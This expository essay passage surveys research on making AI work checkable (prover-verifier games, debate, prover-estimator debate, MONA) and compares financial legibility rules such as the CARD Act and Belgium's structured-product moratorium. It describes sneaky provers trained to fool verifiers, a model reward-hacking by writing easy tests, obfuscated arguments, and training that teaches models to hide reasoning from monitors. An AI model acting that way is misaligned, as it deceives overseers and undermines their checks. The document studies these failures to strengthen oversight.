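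Suppose the prover writes four solutions to this problem and the verifier scores them 4, 3, 1 and 0, for an average of 2. Any solution that scores below average gets a reward of −1. A solution that scores above average gets a reward equal to the difference between its score and the average if its answer suits the prover's role, and minus that difference otherwise.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
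|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, answer 45 | 4 | +2 | −2 |
| Clear, answer 75 | 3 | −1 | +1 |
| Tangled, answer 45 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bad arithmetic, answer 36 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gets no more reward for the tangled solution than for a wrong one, even though the tangled solution's answer is right. This pushes the prover to write clearly, which rewarding only the answer did not do. In the next round, the verifier trains on solutions like the one that gave 75 and learns to score them lower.

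Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that gave a prover the verifier's score if its answer suited its role, and a fixed penalty otherwise. The helpful prover's answer had to be correct and the sneaky prover's incorrect. This worked less well than the main reward, apparently because the two provers settled into different styles, so the verifier could recognize which one had written a solution without learning to find errors. With the main reward, a very small model could tell the provers apart almost perfectly in the first round, but hardly better than chance by the last.

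### What the training achieved

After several rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they had judged the original model's. The helpful prover was considerably more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. According to OpenAI, it improved half as much as that model did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives final accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model, which would mean that the original model started at about 40%.

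The missing 20 percentage points are an example of a legibility tax, the performance given up to keep outputs checkable. Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate may be too high. The model worked out its answer in the same text that people had to check, so making that text readable may have restricted its reasoning. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but its text was easier to read.

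The verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked it with new provers trained only to be sneaky, using three different rewards. When the verifier had been pretrained with a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack succeeded after the first round of the game. When it had been pretrained with a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until the fifth round.

The wrong solutions that earned high scores also changed. Rambling could fool an early verifier, but later the prover did better with a small mistake in an otherwise clear solution. One problem asks how many of 120 glasses of lemonade are left after Alex sells 60% of them. An early solution that the verifier rated highly spent several paragraphs on the meaning of the word "lemonade" and Alex's motives. In a later round, a solution about the cost of paint went through every step in order but gave 1,150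 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the roommates in the problem bought four gallons instead of three. These are only a few examples, and not all the later mistakes were subtle. One solution counted 14 days between November 1 and February 28.

The paper's abstract reports that people also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. This result comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. Ten contractors had a minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over a month. Practice should have made them more accurate, but fatigue could have made them less accurate, and the study can't separate the effect of fatigue from the effect of subtler errors in the solutions. The main study assigned solutions at random but did not include the sneaky prover's. The evidence that training made honest solutions easier to check is therefore stronger than the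 evidence that it made dishonest ones harder to catch.

### How weak can the checker be?

Training went similarly with verifiers from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father repeatedly stated that it would introduce "useful notations" and then gave the answer as 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool.

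Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the solutions, and that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They can't rule out that better training settings would have solved both problems. If their explanation is right, a developer needs a verifier that is clearly weaker than the prover but still competent, and the right size may change with the task.

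They also tested a version much closer to ordinary RLHF, with no roles. The prover's only reward was the verifier's score, whether or not its answer was correct. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then added its solutions to the verifier's training data. In later rounds, the prover generally took longer to exploit the verifier, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. That could mean legibility depends on penalizing convincing wrong answers. However, the human results again come from the flawed pilot study, which had ten contractors and could easily have missed an improvement.

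The method needs problems with known answers, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be legible on these problems would stay legible on others, but they tested only one kind of problem. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) raises the possibility that solutions become less legible to people as problems get harder. If so, researchers would need to find out whether this happens because harder problems need explanations that are harder to follow, or because the helpful prover gives plausible but unsound arguments.

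Letting the checker ask questions might help. If a checker has a 30% chance of missing a flaw in each round of questions, and its mistakes are independent, it will miss the flaw in all five rounds only about 0.2% of the time. More questions would not help much if it makes the same mistake each time. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a language model used as a checker may miss flaws or reject sound arguments when a problem is near the limit of its competence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person may also misjudge a check, even one that the procedure spells out.

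### Solving first and explaining afterward

Kim and Lee argue that the legibility tax comes from giving one model two jobs. They train one model, the solver, only for correct answers and then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learns to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a verifier can check them, and it loses reward if it changes the final answer. A sneaky version of the translator is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it, and learns to make wrong answers convincing. The verifier trains on the output of both versions.

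Kim and Lee tested this on grade-school math, using a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and a verifier with 1.5 billion. The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9% right, so translation barely reduced accuracy. A model trained in a game like Kirchner and colleagues' got 22.3%. That comparison may exaggerate the advantage of splitting the work, because that model had no separate space to reason before it wrote its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score.

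The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, which Kim and Lee call faithfulness. Because this measure compares only final answers, a translator could score well while ignoring the solver's reasoning and writing a new argument that reaches the same number. If the new argument is valid, an overseer can still use it to check the answer, but not to learn how the solver found it.

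Wrong answers are a bigger difficulty. On the 43% of problems the solver got wrong, a faithful translator has to argue for a wrong answer, just as the sneaky translator is meant to. In theory, a sound verifier would reject both translations. But in the experiment, when the solver was wrong, the reward penalized unconvincing translations more than convincing ones, so the translator had no clear incentive to make the solver's mistake visible.

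Kim and Lee's results suggest that a model can be accurate and still produce output that a small verifier can check. They observed that the solutions became shorter and better structured, but they did not test whether people could check the translations, so it is still an open question whether people can understand the output.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A solution to a grade-school problem is short enough for the checker to read in full. For longer work, some researchers hope to use debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, narrowing the dispute until a person can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one system writes a large change to a program and the other looks for bugs. The dispute might narrow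 to which version of a library the company uses, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the code.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem with this idea. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. They found ways to stop several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but they could not stop a tactic they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate, although both knew the conclusion was wrong.

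Suppose a dishonest debater has to defend the false claim that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes. Both debaters know from long experience that it can't, but they can't turn that experience into an argument the judge would follow. The dishonest debater makes two claims:

- The steel came from the stronger of two batches.
- A bridge built with steel from that batch can carry 40 tonnes.

At least one of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater can defend each claim by splitting it in two in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and perhaps only one is false. The honest debater can say there must be a mistake somewhere. But if she challenges a claim at random, she will almost certainly pick a true one, and the judge will see the dishonest debater proved right.

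Each of the 1,024 claims could be short and clear, so penalizing unclear steps would not help. Rejecting all long arguments would not work well either, because honest arguments can be just as long. If the honest debater had needed 1,024 true claims to make her case, her opponent could also have insisted that one was false. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest physics arguments. Each had about 30 claims before it was half finished, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a claim to side with the honest debater.

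Obfuscated arguments resemble the rigged portfolios in Arora and colleagues' work, where buyers may not be able to detect the rigging even with full disclosure. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can probably verify some arguments that are too long for an unaided person to check, but only if the debaters have enough computing power to find a flaw by searching, or if the argument would need many flaws to be wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls obfuscated arguments the primary failure mode for its claim that debate can stand in for a much longer checking process.

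### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by not requiring the second debater to find the flaw. One system, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the main claim is true.
2. The prover divides the claim into a few subclaims and says whether the estimator's probability for the claim was too high or too low.
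3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply that its earlier estimate was off in the direction the prover named, the prover gains reward. If they imply the opposite, it loses reward.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats. In the last round, a person's judgment takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose the prover makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and challenges the 90% as too low, it will be right nine times out of ten and gain 0.1 each time. One time in ten, it will pick the false subclaim and lose 0.9. Its average gain is therefore zero. To do better, it would have to be better than the estimator at locating the flaw.

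The main theorem compares what honest and dishonest provers can earn. It depends on the number of rounds, $d$, and on $\rho$, a measure of how sensitive the argument is to small errors. On questions that meet the theorem's conditions, an honest prover can earn at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

on average, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, there is also an estimator that can hold its average reward to at most

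$$\frac{\Pr(\text{the prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is an error term that more computation can make smaller. A prover that answers only 80% of questions correctly can therefore earn at most about 80% as much as an honest one is guaranteed, so training should favor the honest one. The estimator's computation is a multiple of the prover's that stays manageable if each round has only a few subclaims, but grows exponentially with their number.

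The honest prover's guarantee holds only if the prover knows the answer to every subclaim it might have to defend and the argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an $\varepsilon$ probability of being wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. Say there are 120 studies and 80 are favorable. Overturning 20 of the favorable ones would remove the majority. If those 20 are a random quarter of the 80, each favorable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to fail, so $\rho$ is 4. A proof with 100 essential steps is much more fragile. If one random step is wrong, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the proof still fails, so $\rho$ is 100.

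Stability also affects how many debates training needs. Ignoring constants, it takes about $\rho^d$ debates to get a useful signal. With three rounds, that is 64 debates for an argument as stable as the drug claim and a million for one as fragile as the proof.

Without stability, the estimator can still defeat a dishonest prover, but an honest prover can lose too. In the approval model, the protocol avoids approving flawed work by rejecting some sound work. If an expert knows a claim is true but can support it only with a fragile argument, the protocol will not accept the claim. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for machine-checked proofs instead.

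It is uncertain how well this would work with real models, and the July 2026 version of the paper leaves experiments with language models to future work. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but constructing it the way the proof does requires the correct answers, so training would have to find one some other way. Three of the researchers also found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, caused by how that version defined stability.

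Tests of ordinary debate have had mixed results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, mentions a 2023 study in which debate was effective with skilled human debaters but not when GPT-4 replaced them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between human judges and weaker AI judges. If that difference is general, weak models may be poor substitutes for human judges in tests of debate, even though legibility to a small verifier did seem to carry over to people in Kirchner and colleagues' math experiment.

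### Rewarding only what the overseer can foresee

AI agents that take many steps can also produce plans that overseers don't understand. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so training can reinforce a plan even if nobody can see why it works. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that credit. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Write $r_t$ for the immediate reward for step $t$, and $a_t$ for the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. Leaving out any discount for later rewards, training then tries to increase

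$$r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T \ \text{ (ordinary)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r_t + a_t \ \text{ (MONA)}.$$

An agent trained with MONA can still make long-term plans, but it learns them from the overseer's forecasts rather than from how the plans turn out. A step earns no approval if the overseer can't see why it would help.

In one of their experiments, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. If the task were to sort a list, tests that used only sorted lists would be correct, but a program that returned every list unchanged would pass them all.

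With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, then passed them with programs that did badly on a more thorough set of tests it had not seen. With MONA, writing easy tests did not increase the reward, because the program's later success no longer counted toward the reward for the tests. The model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the thorough ones. The feedback was the same in both cases, and the grader never had to notice that the tests were too easy.

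MONA does not help when a model can carry out the whole trick in one step. In the same experiment, a model could still have written a program that stored the expected output for each test. Writing a tangled program that gets past its reviewer also takes only one step, so MONA would not remove the incentive to do it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, so the overseer still needs work she can read.

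The overseer also has to base approval on her own forecast of the results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on simulated results in another experiment, the model again learned to exploit the reward over several steps. But an overseer who can't use results may approve steps that don't work. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces one of the original experiments, examines how much approval can depend on results before the protection weakens.

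Developers could instead monitor agents and punish any bad behavior they find, but penalizing a model for what a monitor reads can teach it to hide that behavior. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that penalizing only a model's outputs can also make its reasoning less revealing.

MONA prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for an agent trained this way to learn AlphaGo's move 37. In Go, that would be a loss with little benefit, but giving up such strategies is more attractive when results are hard to judge, because a strategy that nobody understands may then have earned a high reward by exploiting a mistake in the scoring. In 2025, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, preferring more monitoring. They developed it for future systems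 whose plans people may not be able to evaluate.

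## What have legibility rules in finance achieved?

Regulators have tried to make financial products easier to judge mainly by changing how sellers describe them and by limiting what sellers may charge or sell. The best evidence concerns American credit cards, where limits on fees saved customers billions of dollars a year, while a new notice on monthly statements saved them very little.

| Rule | What it requires | Evidence of its effect |
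|---|---|---|
| US plain English rule, 1998 | Clear wording in parts of a prospectus | Comparisons over time |
| US CARD Act, 2009 | Limits on card fees, and a repayment notice | Comparison with cards the law did not cover |
| Belgian moratorium, 2011 | No sales of very complex products to most households | The regulator's own counts |
| EU key information document, 2018 | A standard summary with a single cost figure | Surveys of costs |

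### A fee limit and a notice in the same law

The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 both limited fees and required disclosures. From February 2010, a bank could charge a customer for exceeding her credit limit only if she had agreed to such fees in advance, and only once per billing cycle. More fee limits followed that August. The law also required monthly statements to show the total cost of paying off the balance with minimum payments alone, next to the monthly payment that would clear it in 36 months.

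In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015) followed 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks from 2008 to 2012. The law covered consumer cards but not small business cards, which banks sell in much the same way, so the business cards indicate what would have happened without it. If, for example, fees fell from 8% to 3% of balances on consumer cards and from 7% to 6% on business cards, the estimated effect of the law would be a fall of 4 percentage points, because 1 point of the 5-point fall would have happened anyway. This assumes that the two kinds of card would have changed in parallel without the law, as they had before it.

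Among customers with credit scores below 660, the law cut fees by 5.3 percentage points of the average balance, or $57.69 per account a year. Most of the reduction was in fees for exceeding a credit limit. Customers with higher scores had paid less in fees and saved $7.59. Across all cards in the country, the saving comes to about $11.9 billion a year.

The notice did much less. The share of customers paying at the 36-month rate rose by 0.4 percentage points from a base of 5.3%, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this saved at most $57 million a year in interest. Many customers probably never saw the notice, because banks often put it only in the full statement, which online customers had to open separately. The notice was also about repayment, so the study doesn't show how well a clearer notice about fees would have worked.

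Agarwal and colleagues estimate that card companies offset almost none of the lost fees, although critics had expected banks to recover them through higher interest rates. Their data rule out, with 95% confidence, an offset of more than 61%, and even at that limit customers would still have saved about $4.6 billion a year. In Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example, by contrast, a ban on hidden extras would make the rooms more expensive.

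A fee limit can lower customers' total costs only if competition is too weak to make banks pass the fee income back to them and customers don't fully notice the fee. Both conditions seem to have held for credit cards, but they may not hold elsewhere. When the US capped the fees that banks earn on debit card purchases, another study found that banks recovered about 30% of the lost revenue. The credit card study covers only about two years after the law, so it can't show whether banks eventually left the market or invested less. It also couldn't rule out a meaningful change in the number of new accounts.

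### Plain English in a longer document

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had earlier tried to change only how prospectuses were written. From October 1998, the SEC's *Plain English Disclosure* (1998) required companies to write the cover pages, summary and risk factors of a prospectus in short sentences, with everyday words and the active voice. Companies also had to use tables or lists for complicated material and avoid legal jargon and multiple negatives. SEC staff would review drafts and return unclear ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves Plain-English Regulations for Prospectuses* (1998).

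After receiving comments on its proposal, the SEC chose not to limit the length of the summary or the number of risk factors, or to require companies to list the most important risks first. A company could therefore list 60 risks in short, active sentences without helping readers see which ones might ruin the company.

Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Regulation and financial disclosure*, studied filings from 1994 to 2009 and found that the SEC's plain English rule had a substantial effect on how companies wrote. The SEC encouraged plain English in annual reports but did not require it. After the rule, companies were more likely to improve the style of these reports before issuing shares, which suggests that they made more effort when they needed investors' money.

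McClane (2018), in *Regulating Substance Through Form*, measured plain English in 2,255 prospectuses and related documents for companies going public. The SEC's rules increased the use of plain English at first, but the effect faded. Some of the SEC's other attempts to regulate style had no effect, and some were followed by worse writing in the section they targeted.

Meanwhile, the average prospectus for a new share issue grew from just under 43,000 words in 2000 to more than 115,000 in 2015. At 250 words a minute, the reading time rose from about three hours to nearly eight. Easier sentences would have to save readers a lot of effort to make up for the extra length.

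Companies may have lost money by writing badly. If a company sells shares at $20 and they trade at $24 on the first day, it could have raised more. A gap like this often means that investors were unsure what the company was worth. McClane found larger gaps at companies that followed the plain English rules less closely, although the link with a prospectus's overall plain English score was not statistically significant. Companies with better-written prospectuses did not pay significantly higher legal fees.

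These are correlations, and a troubled company might both write badly and worry investors. But if unclear writing costs the issuer money, much of it comes from neglect. In the index funds that deHaan and colleagues studied, by contrast, complexity came with higher fees, so it may have benefited the seller.

A regulator that wants to enforce clear writing also has to measure it. The Fog Index, a common readability formula, penalizes long sentences and words of three or more syllables, including "company". Loughran and McDonald (2014) conclude in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* that the formula suits financial documents poorly, and they propose file size as a simple substitute. File size would reflect the growth in prospectuses, which a formula based on sentences and syllables could miss, but a company could reduce its file size by leaving out useful information.

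### One summary and one number

European regulators tried to reduce what a buyer has to read. Since January 2018, anyone who creates a packaged investment for households in the EU has had to supply a key information document. It includes a standard cost figure called the reduction in yield. A product that would return 4% a year without costs and returns 3.28% with them has a reduction in yield of 0.72%. The figure is meant to include costs built into the price, such as a bank's markup, as well as separate fees.

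That is also the average cost that Belgium's financial regulator, the FSMA, found for 806 structured products offered in Belgium from 2018 to 2022, in its *Study on the costs of structured debt instruments* (2023). Costs ranged from 0.02% to 2%, and distributors' averages ranged from 0.43% to 1.10%.

Differences this large suggest that the standard figure did not lead many buyers to choose the cheaper products. The FSMA doubts that investors compare every product on sale, because they usually buy from the few banks where they are already customers. But without data from before 2018, we can't tell whether the document narrowed the differences.

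The figure was not fully standard either, because some distributors left out fees they charged on top of the product's price. The FSMA had to add these fees back before it could compare products. Suppose an average product runs for eight years and has total costs of 0.72% a year, including a 2% fee on top of the price. Leaving out that fee would lower its reported cost to about 0.47% and make it look cheaper than three quarters of the market.

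Costs did not fall steadily across the EU after the document came in. In 2022 they rose for most types of structured product and most issuers, according to figures from the European regulator ESMA reported by the trade publication SRP. SRP also reported that in 2023 a few large issuers cut the cost of some common types, while other types became more expensive.

The document must also show how an investment might perform. The original method relied heavily on recent returns, and critics objected that products could look most attractive just after prices had risen for several years. The EU later revised the method.

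A requirement to explain a product can also remove it from sale. FESE, an association of European stock exchanges, cites a study of 11,025 corporate bonds that retail investors could not trade on the Stuttgart exchange in January 2024. About 60% were unavailable because the rules required a key information document and nobody had written one. A company that raises most of its money from professional investors has little reason to write one. FESE has an interest in opening these bonds to more buyers because its members earn money from trading. Still, its example shows that an honest issuer may respond to a requirement by withdrawing from the retail market.

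Simpler cost information can help people choose. In *Financial Literacy, Information, and Demand Elasticity*, Hastings and Tejeda-Ashton asked participants in Mexico's pension system to choose between funds. When participants with little financial knowledge saw fees in pesos instead of percentages, they paid more attention to fees and chose cheaper funds. The choices were hypothetical, and the funds had no chance to respond by changing their fees.

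Mexico introduced an official index that combined each fund's fees into one number, and Fabian Duarte and Justine Hastings found that funds learned to game it. To see how, suppose the index is calculated for a worker who pays in 1,000 pesos a year and has 5,000 saved, while the fund's typical customer pays in the same amount but has 20,000 saved.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fee on contributions | 5% | 2% |
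| Yearly fee on savings | 1% | 1.4% |
| Cost used in the index | 100 pesos | 90 pesos |
| Cost to the typical customer | 250 pesos | 300 pesos |

The fund looks 10% cheaper but charges its typical customer 20% more. The more closely buyers follow the index, the more the fund gains from such a change. A regulator could make such changes more difficult by publishing costs for several kinds of worker, but each additional number makes funds harder to compare.

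### Limits on complexity itself

A few European countries restricted complex products directly. Célérier and Vallée describe Norway as the only country to ban sales of structured products to retail investors, which it did in 2008. In 2010, France limited payoff formulas to three features, but only for products that put the buyer's capital at risk.

Belgium's rule is the most detailed. In June 2011, the FSMA asked banks, insurers and other distributors to stop selling "particularly complex" structured products to households from August 1. Belgians held about €85 billion of structured products at the time, compared with about €200 billion in regulated savings accounts. According to the FSMA's *Moratorium on the Distribution of Particularly Complex Structured Products* (2011), a product has to pass four tests in order:

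1. **Can the buyer follow what the product depends on?** Listed shares, well-known stock indices, interest rates and gold qualify. Hedge funds and most commodities do not. A custom index can qualify if it includes at least 16 shares, has an economic rationale, serves the customer's interest, and comes with published information about its contents.
2. **Is the strategy simple enough?** A product fails if a tiny change in the index can have a disproportionate effect on the payment, or if the buyer shares in losses without sharing at least equally in gains. It also fails if it attracts buyers with a temporary fixed return, with some exceptions for interest-rate products, or if the seller advertises capital protection that is only conditional.
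3. **Does the formula have three mechanisms or fewer?** Mechanisms that guarantee a minimum return or average out fluctuations do not count.
4. **Are the costs, the issuer and the value clear?** Advertising has to disclose all costs, including those built into the price. The seller also has to make clear who issued the product and publish its market value at least every three months.

We can apply these tests to the products described earlier, although none was subject to the moratorium. Unigarant, the German product with a single feature, would pass the first three if its index was familiar, and the fourth if the bank disclosed its costs.

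Fixeo would pass the first test because the Euro Stoxx 50 is a well-known index. It would fail the second because the buyer's loss jumps from nothing to about 40% once the index ends more than 40% down, and because she bears large losses without sharing equally in large gains. Yet Fixeo has only three features by Célérier and Vallée's count, which would have satisfied the French limit.

Jayanne 4 would fail the Belgian test too, because a tiny fall in one of its four indices could remove a whole year's credit. The French limit would not have applied, because the product guaranteed the buyer's capital. Most structured products in Belgium also had capital protection, so it mattered that the Belgian moratorium included them, according to a researcher quoted in *Belgium's moratorium on retail structured products dissected*.

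The third Belgian test can be too lenient about averaging. The FSMA doesn't count averaging because it considers the feature useful to the customer, and averaging does protect a buyer against a sudden fall at the end. But it also makes the product harder to value, and it can reduce the buyer's return. If an index rises steadily by 40% over eight years, the average of its six-monthly readings is only about 21% above the starting level, so the buyer loses nearly half of the rise.

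### Why sellers joined, and what they stopped selling

The moratorium is voluntary. The FSMA's *General questions on the purpose of the moratorium* explains that this allowed the market to change quickly while the regulator consulted on permanent rules. The only stated penalty for breaking the commitment is that the FSMA may remove a distributor's name from a public list. Still, almost all Belgian financial institutions signed up, according to Febelfin, their industry federation.

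Two features probably made joining the moratorium easier. Distributors can exempt the part of a customer's money at the institution that exceeds €500,000. They can also ask the FSMA about a product before selling it, and the FSMA says it aims to answer requests for approval within five working days. The regulator meant to replace the moratorium with binding rules, but in March 2026 it was still publishing the list of distributors that had voluntarily joined (*Lijst van de distributeurs die vrijwillig zijn toegetreden tot het moratorium*). A lawyer quoted in GlobalCapital's *SFOA* argued that the moratorium had removed the incentive to write those rules.

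In 2014, the FSMA blocked 46 products, according to SRP. The numbers fell in later years, when the FSMA was examining a few dozen products with new features each year:

| Year | Products examined | Products blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 39 | 16 |
| 2019 | 35 | 10 |
| 2020 | 38 | 12 |
| 2021 | 20 | 4 |
| 2022 | 16 | 5 |

The number of products blocked in 2018 is uncertain, because SRP first reported 16 and later 20. According to SRP, the FSMA blocked none in 2023 and described the products as less complex than before.

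Rejections could have fallen because the market became simpler, because sellers learned what would pass, or because they proposed fewer new designs. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and 2023. Banks need fewer conditions to advertise a high return when rates are higher, so Belgian products might have become simpler in 2023 even without the moratorium.

Sales are equally hard to interpret. The moratorium sharply reduced the number of new products, according to *Q&A*, an interview with the FSMA's policy adviser Hendrik Van Driessche. But SRP reported that sales reached an eight-year high in the first quarter of 2023, with capital-protected and fixed-income products prominent. Estimating the moratorium's effect would require a comparison with a similar country that had no moratorium, which the available figures don't provide.

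Simpler products were not necessarily cheap. The average cost the FSMA found, 0.72% a year, is close to the 0.76% markup that Célérier and Vallée estimated for European products in 2009 and 2010, although the FSMA's measure includes more kinds of cost. The FSMA also noticed that costs rose with interest rates in late 2022. Higher rates let a bank take a larger margin while advertising the same return. The four tests don't prevent this, because they restrict how a product works without limiting its cost.

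Since 2019, the EU has let banks hold less capital against securitizations that qualify as simple, transparent and standardised. These deals can't contain other securitizations, which rules out the CDOs built from CDOs that Arora and colleagues considered especially vulnerable to rigging. The capital relief goes to the investor, so the seller gains from simplifying a deal only if investors will pay more for it.

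### Where did the complexity go?

In Belgium, some of the complexity seems to have moved from the payoff formula into the index. More than 40% of the products in the FSMA's cost study depended on custom indices, which algorithms build using complicated calculations based on factors such as share volatility and dividends. A formula that pays half of any rise in such an index has only one mechanism, but the buyer still can't easily tell how much the index is likely to rise.

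For example, a bank could use an index that includes the dividends paid by the shares in it but subtracts a fixed 5% a year. If the shares pay 3%, the index falls behind an ordinary index of the same shares by about 2 percentage points a year and is about 15% lower after eight years. A buyer could read the formula correctly and still overestimate the return.

SRP reports that proprietary indices, which banks create themselves, were often the reason the FSMA rejected products in 2020, and that all five products it blocked in 2022 used them. Products based on custom or benchmark indices also had higher costs on average than other products, though license fees may explain part of the difference from products based on interest rates. The moratorium's limit on mechanisms in the formula gave banks a reason to put complexity elsewhere, but they had other reasons to use custom indices, and nobody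 has shown that the moratorium caused the switch.

The moratorium applies only to distribution in Belgium, and the lawyer quoted by GlobalCapital pointed out that Belgian investors could still buy complex products on foreign exchanges that they could no longer buy on Euronext Brussels. It is unclear how many did. Investors who seek out a foreign exchange are probably more experienced than the customers the FSMA mainly wanted to protect.

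Célérier and Vallée suggest that an earlier rule may have made products more complex. The EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID) of 2007 required distributors to disclose their commercial and management fees. A bank that had to show these fees had more reason to take its profit through a hidden markup, and complicated formulas may have made the markup harder to notice.

The idea is plausible but difficult to test. Célérier and Vallée point out that the directive took effect at about the same time across Europe and different kinds of investment, leaving no obvious comparison group. They also note that the financial crisis followed almost immediately. The rise in complexity from 2002 to 2010 also began before the directive. The later key information document includes built-in costs, so it should reduce the advantage of moving a fee into the price, but the FSMA's study starts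 in 2018 and can't show whether the document had that effect.

The CARD Act study looked for a similar shift and found almost none, but it examined interest rates and other card income, not the design of investments. The boom in Indian closed-end funds is closer to what Célérier and Vallée have in mind, because it followed a rule that restricted gradual charges in open-end funds but not in closed-end ones.

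The Belgian moratorium avoided one version of this problem by covering funds, insurance contracts, notes and deposits. Van Driessche said he had seen no evidence that investors had switched to complex products in other legal forms, according to *Belgian regulator defends structured products moratorium*. He acknowledged that some of the assets and indices that products had depended on disappeared from the market. Some of those products might have suited a buyer who understood them, and the FSMA's counts of blocked products do not measure that loss.

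## What should a legibility requirement for AI work say?

A rule that AI work must be understandable is too vague to enforce. An expert with a week to study a program could find it understandable when a newcomer with ten minutes would not. Anyone who writes a legibility requirement has to make at least five choices, each of which can make the rule weak or strict.

| Choice | Weak version | Strict version |
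|---|---|---|
| Reader | Anyone the producer picks | A qualified person who had no part in the work |
| Time | No limit | Four hours |
| Test | The reader says she understands | The reader finds errors that someone has planted |
| Burden of proof | The reader has to find a flaw | The producer has to show that readers can check the work |
| Failure | A note in a log | The work goes back, and the producer loses reward |

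Without a time limit for the reader, almost any program would pass a legibility requirement, since experts can decipher it given enough hours. Confusing work also gets through if a reader who is unsure about it can reject it only by pointing to a flaw. A practical reason to put the burden of proof on the producer instead is that an AI system can usually write a clearer version with much less work than a person needs to decipher a tangled one.

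The consequences of failing review matter because an AI system can try again with little effort. Suppose a reader wrongly passes a flawed program 5% of the time. If an agent can submit ten slightly different versions and the reader's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%. A rule therefore has to limit resubmissions or count each rejection against the agent in training.

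### One code change under four rules

Suppose an AI agent submits a 6,000-line change to a company's billing software, and a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour. She would need 20 hours to read the whole change, but the company gives her four.

The simplest rule is a cap on size, say 400 lines per change. The agent then splits its work into 15 parts. The reviewer can read each part in 80 minutes, but all 15 still take 20 hours, so the company has to pay for more reviewing or accept less work. Splitting also hides some flaws. One part might store prices in cents while another still reads them as dollars, and each part would look correct alone. With 15 parts, 105 pairs could conflict this way. The agent could also get around the cap by moving logic into configuration files that don't count toward it, much as complexity in Belgium seems to have moved into indices. The cap is hardest on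 useful work that can't be divided, such as a new data format that every part of the software has to adopt at once.

The company could instead require the agent to attach a two-page explanation, which takes 15 minutes to read. This hinders difficult work very little, unless no short explanation would be accurate. But the agent can leave out any problems with the code, and a fluent explanation may make the reviewer check the code less carefully.

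An explanation is more useful if it makes claims the reviewer can test. Suppose an agent changes a company's billing code and explains that bills will change only for customers on annual plans. The company runs last month's 50,000 bills through the old and new code and finds that 1,000 differ, including 10 for customers on monthly plans. Those 10 bills show that the explanation is wrong and where the reviewer should look. An agent could avoid failing such tests by making only vague or safe claims, so the rule has to specify which questions an explanation must answer.

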